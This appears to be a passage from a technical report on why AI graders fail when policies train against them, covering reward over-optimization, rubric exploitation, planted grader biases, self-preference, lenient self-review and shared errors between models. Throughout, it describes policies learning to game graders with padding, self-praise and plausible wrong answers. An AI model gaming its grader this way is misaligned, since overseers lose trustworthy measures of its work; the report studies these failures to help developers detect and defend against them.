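An AI grader that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can still fail when a model trains against it. Mistakes that are rare on a fixed set of test answers become more common during training, because the model learns to write more of whatever scored well, including any kind of bad answer that the grader overrates.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's bear stories ends by praising itself, and that the grader scores such stories 0.5 too high. A developer who checked 200 stories would probably not see one. But a policy that writes 16 stories per prompt will produce one about every 63 prompts, often with the highest score in its group. In the ideal case described earlier, training multiplies the odds of such an ending by exp(0.5/β), or about 22,000 if the penalty constant β is 0.05. The share of self-praising stories then rises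 from 0.1% to 96%, so the same grader now gives nearly every story too high a score.

### The rise and fall of the true score

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the grader's score lowers the true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization of reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judgment. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

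They optimized in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score R followed a simple curve in each case:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have shifted from the starting model's. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the small model's mistakes offset it.

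With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would make the chosen answer worse on average, even though the small model's score would keep rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

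Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the labelled pairs. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, the small reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in its scores can't explain the fall. If noise varies as much as quality does, an answer that scores two points above average will typically be only one point better than average, but higher-scoring answers will still tend to be better.

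Larger reward models and more labels both improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't raise the gold score reached at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

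They also calculated the benefit of training a new reward model on fresh labels during the run. If the policy covers the same distance d in k rounds, each with its own reward model, the final gold score should rise by b × d × log k. They derived this formula from their reinforcement learning curve and didn't test it. The experiment also leaves out human graders' mistakes, because the gold model's scores were defined as correct.

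### A weak grader and a strong one

An AI grader with a rubric has to check specific claims, which might make it harder to exploit than a reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with four training runs, including the medical run described earlier. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the grader.

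A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded some of the same answers but did not influence training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria that most of the panel rejected. For the strong grader, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

The researchers then compared checkpoints 25 updates apart, using 300 test prompts in each subject. They identified the criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits are worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 130, the rate is 65%.

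| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, the panel judged about two thirds of what the policy seemed to have newly learned to be wrong. The policy writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint, so some new credits arise by chance, and these make up a larger share once real improvement slows. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy was getting steadily better at fooling the grader.

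A separate test on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, suggests that quality fell. The score of the model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates against the weak grader also rose by about 25 points.

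The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. For the bear story, a grader might accept "the bear befriends a seal and says goodbye" when there is no goodbye, infer that the bear went home because it was tired of the beach, or count a walrus as a seal. The weak grader made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting each criterion with two requirements into two criteria would presumably prevent many mistakes like the missing goodbye, with little extra work.

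### How far can the panel be trusted?

The panel is also made up of AI graders, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. A perfect score is 100.

| Grader | Match with medical experts | Match with science experts |
|---|---|---|
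| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The panel members matched the experts better than the weak grader did, which supports the results for the weak runs. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so this comparison gives little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. The 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong runs may therefore include many of the panel's own mistakes.

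The experts also judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained for hundreds of updates against a grader. The panel could do worse on answers from such a policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning models also learned to fool the stronger grader meant to check them.

### Planting a bias in the grader

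A real grader has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of every answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by planting one known bias at a time. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave each answer a clean score based on its rubric. The same model then checked for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and the software added 0.5 to the score if the feature was present. The total was the reward for training the policy, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

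The researchers planted four biases in each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy began to exploit the bias while the clean score stalled or fell. The table gives the training step at which this began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Medical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | Not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
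| A particular format | 301 | Not exploited |

Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers early in training. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a good answer contained self-praise were a little over half the odds for a bad one, so rewarding good answers tended to discourage it. Blessings and the favoured words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy exploited them much sooner. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

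A developer who stopped at step 450 would have concluded that the grader's bias toward self-praising responses was harmless. Once the policy began exploiting a bias, the exploitation usually spread quickly. The format bias was the exception, probably because the small policy had trouble producing the format. When the researchers directly asked it to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

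Exploitation also hurt performance on medical questions. The untrained policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean score raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI model compares answers, some of the affected policies lost little or nothing. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model grading Arena-Hard has biases similar to the training grader's. A second AI grader with the same weakness as the first is a poor check on it.

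### Why the error rate says so little

Gupta and Joshi mostly review research on tasks where a program or a model compares each answer with a trusted reference. They find that how often a grader makes mistakes matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them.

Random mistakes mainly weaken the training signal. In theory, it shrinks in proportion to

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

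J is also the denominator in the formula for correcting a pass rate. In that example J was 0.65, so a policy trained against that grader should learn at roughly 65% of the normal speed. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Other models are less robust, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

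A mistake that the policy can trigger at will is much more damaging. In arithmetic experiments, a flaw that rewarded wrong answers for containing "python" reduced the policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. A flaw that rewarded the opening word "Certainly" limited accuracy to 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the policy used it before training.

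This helps explain why some researchers report that an imperfect grader is good enough and others report that errors ruin training. It also means that a more accurate grader can help a great deal or very little. In one comparison, graders that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a much more accurate checker for maths answers raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

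Developers can also retrain a grader on whatever has fooled it. In one study, researchers searched for short pieces of text that made a grader accept wrong answers, and fine-tuned the grader to reject them. The average number of wrong answers accepted in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen with the original grader disappeared. A new search found other pieces of text that fooled the retrained graders 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining helps, but a developer would have to keep searching for text that fools the grader.

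The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and only seven tested a defence against exploitable mistakes during reinforcement learning.

### When the rubric is the problem

Even a grader that applied every criterion correctly could reward bad answers if the rubric left something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

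| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics encouraged this trade. In the 500 rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a symptom, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 3.6% depended on whether the answer was free of errors. A policy that adds enough material to satisfy another 10% of the rubric but gets a fact wrong still gains at least 6.4 points. During training, the average length of answers nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the answers contained more false claims. The researchers note that these are correlations and don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

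The panel's preference for the untrained model also depends on the criteria it was given. Its members worked without the rubric for each prompt, but their instructions were to include conciseness among the qualities they rated, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the trained model had learned to do. The same training had raised the model's score on HealthBench by about ten points.

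These two AI-graded results conflict, and doctors who read the answers could help decide between them. Reading 200 pairs of answers would take about 17 hours at five minutes a pair.

A stronger grader helped even here. In a comparison that used GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weak training grader and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. The trained model still lost most comparisons in all four runs, so the rubrics also needed improving.

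Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, and updating rubrics during training, but didn't test these ideas. Listing facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than anticipating every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded. Starting from a good answer seems to help. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't.

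In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric unchanged but hid part of it at each training step. The software ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for a prompt, and ignores the same ones for all 16 answers so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then raises the score only some of the time.

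If two criteria both ask for clear language, and each is independently ignored 50% of the time, at least one will count 75% of the time. Ignoring or keeping both together reduces this to 50%, and this version worked better in the experiments.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini and tested them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On science questions, Claude's score for the largest model peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. With dropout, which hid half of the criteria, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. On medical questions, the average score late in training was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the average to 27.0%.

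Dropout adds little overhead and seems worth using, though each result comes from a single run. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a much better model than using dropout and continuing to step 600.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer can't use the training grader's own score to decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, that score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

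One proposed signal comes from the policy itself. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, has it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The method needs no second grader, but it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is bad.

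A developer can also test each checkpoint with people or a more expensive grader, as Ye and Benton did with their expert. Smaller declines take more verdicts to detect. If people gave 200 independent pass/fail verdicts at each of two checkpoints, the difference in pass rate would have a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 21 points, as in the science run without dropout. To detect a three-point fall from a pass rate of about 30%, they would need around 1,800 verdicts per checkpoint.

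Reading the logs may reveal a problem sooner. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late answers, looks for habits that have become more common, and estimates when the exploitation began. It had no access to the clean scores or the planted biases. It found the problem in all six affected runs. Its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Each run had only one planted bias, so an ordinary run would probably be harder to diagnose.

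Stopping early keeps the gains made so far but gives up whatever the policy might still have learned. A developer who wants to continue could use a trusted grader for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, policies that would have stalled kept improving slowly when a perfect grader was used at every tenth step. Preventing a collapse took a perfect grader at every second step, and even then the policies kept using the trick. Using a trusted grader that often in a run the size of the medical one would require about 500,000 trusted verdicts.

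## What goes wrong when a model grades itself?

The cheapest grader for a policy is often the policy itself, because the developer doesn't have to train or pay for another model. The grader may also improve as the policy does. But a model that grades its own answers may prefer them to better ones from other models, grade them too leniently because the conversation presents them as its own work, or miss the mistakes it made when writing them. These problems are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

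### Self-rewarding training

In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained what they called self-rewarding language models. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a few thousand examples of answering and grading. A separate Llama 2 chat model, which the training didn't change, wrote new prompts. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without using a separate reward model. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

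Yuan and colleagues reported that the model got better at both answering and grading. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, rose from 9.9% before the first round of self-grading to 20.4% after the second. A GPT-4 model judged these comparisons, so the win rates aren't based on the model's grades of its own answers. But the answers also more than doubled in length, and some of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers.

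### How much do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference bias is the share of comparisons in which a grader picks its own answer minus the share in which its answer is really better. Suppose a model's answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons. As the grader, it picks its own answer in 54 of those 60 and in 16 of the other 40. It has picked itself 70 times, so its bias is 10 points. In general,

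bias = (1 − win rate) × (share of its worse answers it picks) − win rate × (share of its better answers it rejects)

which here is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.10.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that even this measure exaggerates self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so when it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, it may be guessing. The researchers therefore kept the grader, the question and the correct answer the same, and replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If a grader picks its own wrong answer 45% of the time and the other model's 42% of the time, only the three-point difference counts as self-preference.

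They applied this control to 37,448 comparisons, using the methods of four earlier studies. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those methods had measured, and about half the results lost statistical significance. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior ones.

The remaining tenth is an average that hides a pattern. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice test.

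| Grader's size (parameters) | Picked its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The last row is based on only 50 wrong answers. But the excess also rose on AlpacaEval's general requests, from zero or less in models with up to three billion parameters to 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore have more real self-preference, even though they are better graders overall.

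*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. This gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was close to the largest possible for it, because the other models already ranked its answers about second on average.

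*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company K-Dense, also found strong self-preference in GPT-5.6 Sol. Three AI graders scored the work of nine models on 178 scientific requests. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points out of 10, after the researchers adjusted for its general strictness and for the other graders' scores for that work. Grok 4.5 favoured its own by only 0.11. The pooled scores put GPT-5.6 Sol first, 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but the scores from either of the other two graders alone would have put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

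Not every model favours itself. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two outside AI graders had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a model picked its own answer regardless of which answer came first, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference either way. The results ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

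Much of the disagreement comes from the lack of a trusted measure of quality. Ansari's and Yang's teams both used other AI models as the standard for open-ended answers, and the physicians' review of the medical answers was still incomplete. If a model's standard for good medical advice includes citing sources, it will probably cite them in its own answers and rank such answers highly. These methods count that as self-preference, even if doctors would also prefer those answers. Still, two separate studies found that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work unusually strongly, which is a good reason to test each grader instead of relying on an average.

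Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the graders must be responding to something in the answers themselves. Removing the rubric made almost no difference either. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer on each of five qualities and took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A simpler remedy is to keep a model off the panel that grades it.

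Self-preference harms training most when the answers come from different models. In self-rewarding training, every answer comes from the same policy, so if the grader adds half a point to all of them, their order and the training signal don't change. But the bonus may differ between answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) cites earlier work that traced self-preference to graders favouring text to which they assign high probability. A grader with that tendency could favour its most predictable answers and gradually make the policy's answers less varied.

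### Grading work in the same conversation

Coding assistants often write a change to a program and then review it when the user asks whether it is correct. Khullar and colleagues found that this arrangement makes models more lenient. They tested ten models on coding and other tasks. They presented the same work either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the grader's own part of the conversation, as something it had just written.

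One coding test measured how well the ratings separated patches (changes to a program) that passed the software's tests from patches that failed. It used AUROC, the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it had written the patch in an earlier message, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The grader put about 11% of such pairs in the wrong order in the single-reply case, compared with 1% in a new conversation. The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

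Telling a grader that it had written the patch typically changed its score by less than half a point out of 10. The leniency was strongest when the model had actually written the work. When the researchers put another model's patches in the same position, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who validates a grader on a stored set of other models' answers could therefore get an excellent result and still have a lenient grader in practice.

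Letting the model reason more before rating had no consistent effect. The simplest remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and grade it there, which takes a little more compute because the grader must reread everything. The critique step in Constitutional AI used a follow-up request like the ones that produced leniency here, but it told the model to look for harm, which may have counteracted the effect. The leniency tests were short and simple, so it isn't clear how much leniency would build up over a long task.

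### Self-play on school mathematics

Even a grader that doesn't favour its own work can share the policy's blind spots. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed how training can exploit them. The experiment used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and graded them without seeing the correct solutions. Software paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected, and Zhou trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

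A program separately compared the policy's final answers with the correct ones, but the grader never saw the results and training didn't use them. Zhou also switched off the policy's reasoning and made it answer in a fixed format. This kept the policy's accuracy low, so Zhou could observe how the grader handled wrong answers.

On the 1,319 test problems, the share of its own answers that the model graded as passing rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while its true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Continuing for five rounds kept the pass rate near 90% without a clear gain in accuracy.

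The self-assigned reward caused the rise. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three points. The answers had also changed. On a smaller set of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original grader accepted 65% of the untrained policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding doesn't explain why they passed. They looked well organised but contained arithmetic mistakes.

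Neither of the other two problems explains this result. The instructions presented each answer as a student's work in a user's message, not as the grader's own. Graders from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, although they had written none of them.

The size of the gap follows from the grader's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. Accepted wrong answers raise the pass rate above the true accuracy, and rejected correct answers lower it, so

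gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

This is the formula for self-preference bias, with accuracy in place of the win rate. Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate 0.651 and the false-negative rate 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51, so the grader was already badly wrong before the policy had learned from it.

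The gap is largest when the grader accepts every wrong answer and rejects no correct one, which makes it equal to 1 − accuracy. This ceiling is no great discovery, because it only restates the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The interesting result is how close training came to it:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, maths, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
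| 8 billion parameters, maths, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4 billion parameters, maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4 billion parameters, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

A policy that is usually right produces few wrong answers that a grader could mistake for correct ones. On the factual questions, the grader was slightly too strict even after training.

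### Why did a panel of three accept most of the wrong answers?

A common defence is to use several graders and accept an answer only if all of them do. Zhou formed a panel of the original Qwen grader, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each accepted in one of the three runs.

| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
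| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

The panel did best in this run. Over all three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

If the graders' mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted a wrong answer 24% of the time before training (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76). They did so 44% of the time, hardly better than Llama on its own, because they mostly accepted the same wrong answers. After training, graders with independent mistakes would have accepted 47%, not far below the actual 55%. The main problem by then was that training had raised each grader's error rate, so each one accepted most wrong answers. Choosing graders with unrelated mistakes would therefore have helped a good deal before training, but only a little afterward.

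Zhou also proved that no ordinary voting rule can solve this problem if all the graders respond to the same signs of plausibility. Suppose each grader is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Then the panel is too, under a unanimity rule, a majority rule, or any other rule in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. A policy can therefore get more of its wrong answers accepted by making them look more plausible. Real graders don't respond to exactly the same signs, but the overlap in their mistakes suggests that the assumption is roughly right here.

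Training a policy with the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen grader that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had learned something that worked on graders in general.

### Making the grader answer first

Zhou told the grader to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The next version required the grader to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the grader could see the policy's answer throughout.

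A grader that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This grader solved about 93% of the problems, so that should happen at most 7% of the time. In practice it happens less often, because two faulty calculations seldom produce the same number. When the grader was only told to solve the problem, its false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it must have either let the policy's answer influence its solution or ignored the solution when it gave its verdict.

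The successful version set the grader's answer in advance and required it to reject any answer that didn't match. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, but a developer can easily make both. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar improvement when GPT-4 solved maths problems separately before grading answers to them.

Hiding the policy's answer until the grader had finished worked equally well. When Zhou used this stricter grader to supply the rewards, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy still didn't improve over two short rounds.

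Having the grader solve the problem first helps only if the grader can solve it. In a test with 120 programming problems, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a grader picked the one it rated highest. Hidden unit tests then showed which programs worked. When the small model graded its own programs, the gap between the grader's pass rate and the true pass rate was 59 points. Making it solve the problem first raised the gap to 64 points, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. With a grader of eight billion parameters, the same step reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

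This is a serious restriction. On the school problems, the grader solved 93% while the policy solved about 20%, presumably because the grader could work through each problem and the policy couldn't. A developer with a grader that accurate could use its solutions as training data. Developers most need help with problems that neither the policy nor the grader can solve reliably, and the method helps much less with those. The method also requires answers that a program can match. Two good stories about a bear at the beach will never be identical, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks for future research.

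### How far does the self-play result extend?

The main experiment used small models, school maths and a policy that wasn't allowed to reason, so its 74-point gap is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a leading developer's training run. With reasoning switched on, the gap was under nine points. Zhou treats the ban on reasoning as a way to study low accuracy, because policies also have low accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability. The programming test supports this. The small model reasoned normally there but still got about 70% of its programs wrong, and its own grader overestimated its success by about 28 points before any selection or training. But Zhou didn't train a policy on those problems, and the larger gap of 59 points came from picking the best of 16 programs.

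Self-grading doesn't fail every time. In three of five runs where Gemma 3 12B was trained on its own grades, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points without any clear change in accuracy. It didn't rise in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B was less vulnerable because it graded its own answers more strictly, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones before training. Zhou suggests estimating the danger before training starts by multiplying the grader's initial false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B on the maths problems, this gives 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. The estimate requires some correct labels, but far fewer than training would.

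These results are compatible with the gains from self-rewarding training. Simonds and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning from a model's own scores improved its performance without reference answers. A model can improve this way when its scores usually distinguish good answers from bad ones. Problems arise when the model is often wrong and can't detect its errors, and the pass rate it gives itself doesn't show which case applies.

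### Errors and traits that related models share

Zhou's panel shows that a grader from another company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. A larger study by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), which compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models, suggests that this is a general problem. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Better graders may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes, even if they make fewer of them.

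Graders' mistakes overlap on harder work too. On the programming problems, Zhou found that 16% of the wrong programs got past all three graders, two from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, which is 2.4 times as many as if their mistakes had been independent. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI graders also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A developer choosing a second grader should therefore look at which answers it gets wrong, as well as its accuracy and the company that made it.

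A grader can also favour a model trained on its output, a bias that Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) called *preference leakage*. Developers often use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and then use the same large model to grade the result. Li and colleagues found that graders favoured such "student" models. They studied cases where the grader and the model that wrote the data were the same, where one derived from the other, and where both belonged to the same family. The student may pick up its teacher's style along with its knowledge, so its answers resemble the grader's own. Keeping a model from grading its own answers doesn't prevent this, so the developer also has to record which model wrote the training data.

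The K-Bench results contain a possible example of family preference. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second among the nine models, while both other graders ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was favouritism or a real difference in how the graders judged quality.

A model can even pass on traits to a related model through data that has no visible connection to those traits. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before. In another experiment, the first model had learned harmful behaviour, and some of that behaviour passed to the copy even after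 the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared when the two models shared a base model and mostly vanished when they didn't. Self-rewarding training meets that condition, since the policy learns from text that an earlier version of itself wrote. A person who read every item might find nothing wrong with the text. But Cloud and colleagues trained their copies on text, so their experiments don't show that a grader's scores alone can carry a trait. A developer worried about inherited traits could have a model with a different base write the training data, although that model may still make many of the same mistakes.

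## How do developers check training data that no person reads?

A developer who can't pay people to read a million graded answers can have them read a random sample. If a large sample contains no defects, such as wrong labels or faulty tasks, defects are probably rare in the rest of the data too. AI reviewers can read all the data and usually find more defects for the same human effort, but their findings don't show how many defects they missed.

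### What a random sample can show

If a share p of the items is defective, the probability that n randomly chosen items contain no defect is

(1 − p)^n

If 1 in 10,000 items were defective, a random sample of 30,000 would contain no defects about 5% of the time. So a developer whose reviewers read 30,000 random items and find no defects can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 are defective. The usual shortcut, the rule of three, puts the limit at 3/n, where n is the number of items read, so 300 clean items give a limit of 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%. If the reviewers found one defect among the 30,000, the limit would rise to about 1 in 6,300.

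Reading 30,000 items would take about 1,190 hours at the crowd workers' pace of 25.2 ratings an hour, and cost $132,000 at Mercor's average rate. A large developer can afford that. But a limit of 1 defect in 10,000 answers still allows up to 100 in a million, and a policy can learn from a rare defect if the defect earns a high enough reward.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). Saunders and colleagues' labellers, working alone, found a deliberately hidden fault 27% of the time. At that rate, reviewers could only conclude that fewer than about 1 in 2,700 items were defective. If people cannot see a defect at all, as with the number sequences that passed on a preference for owls, a sample of any size will look clean.

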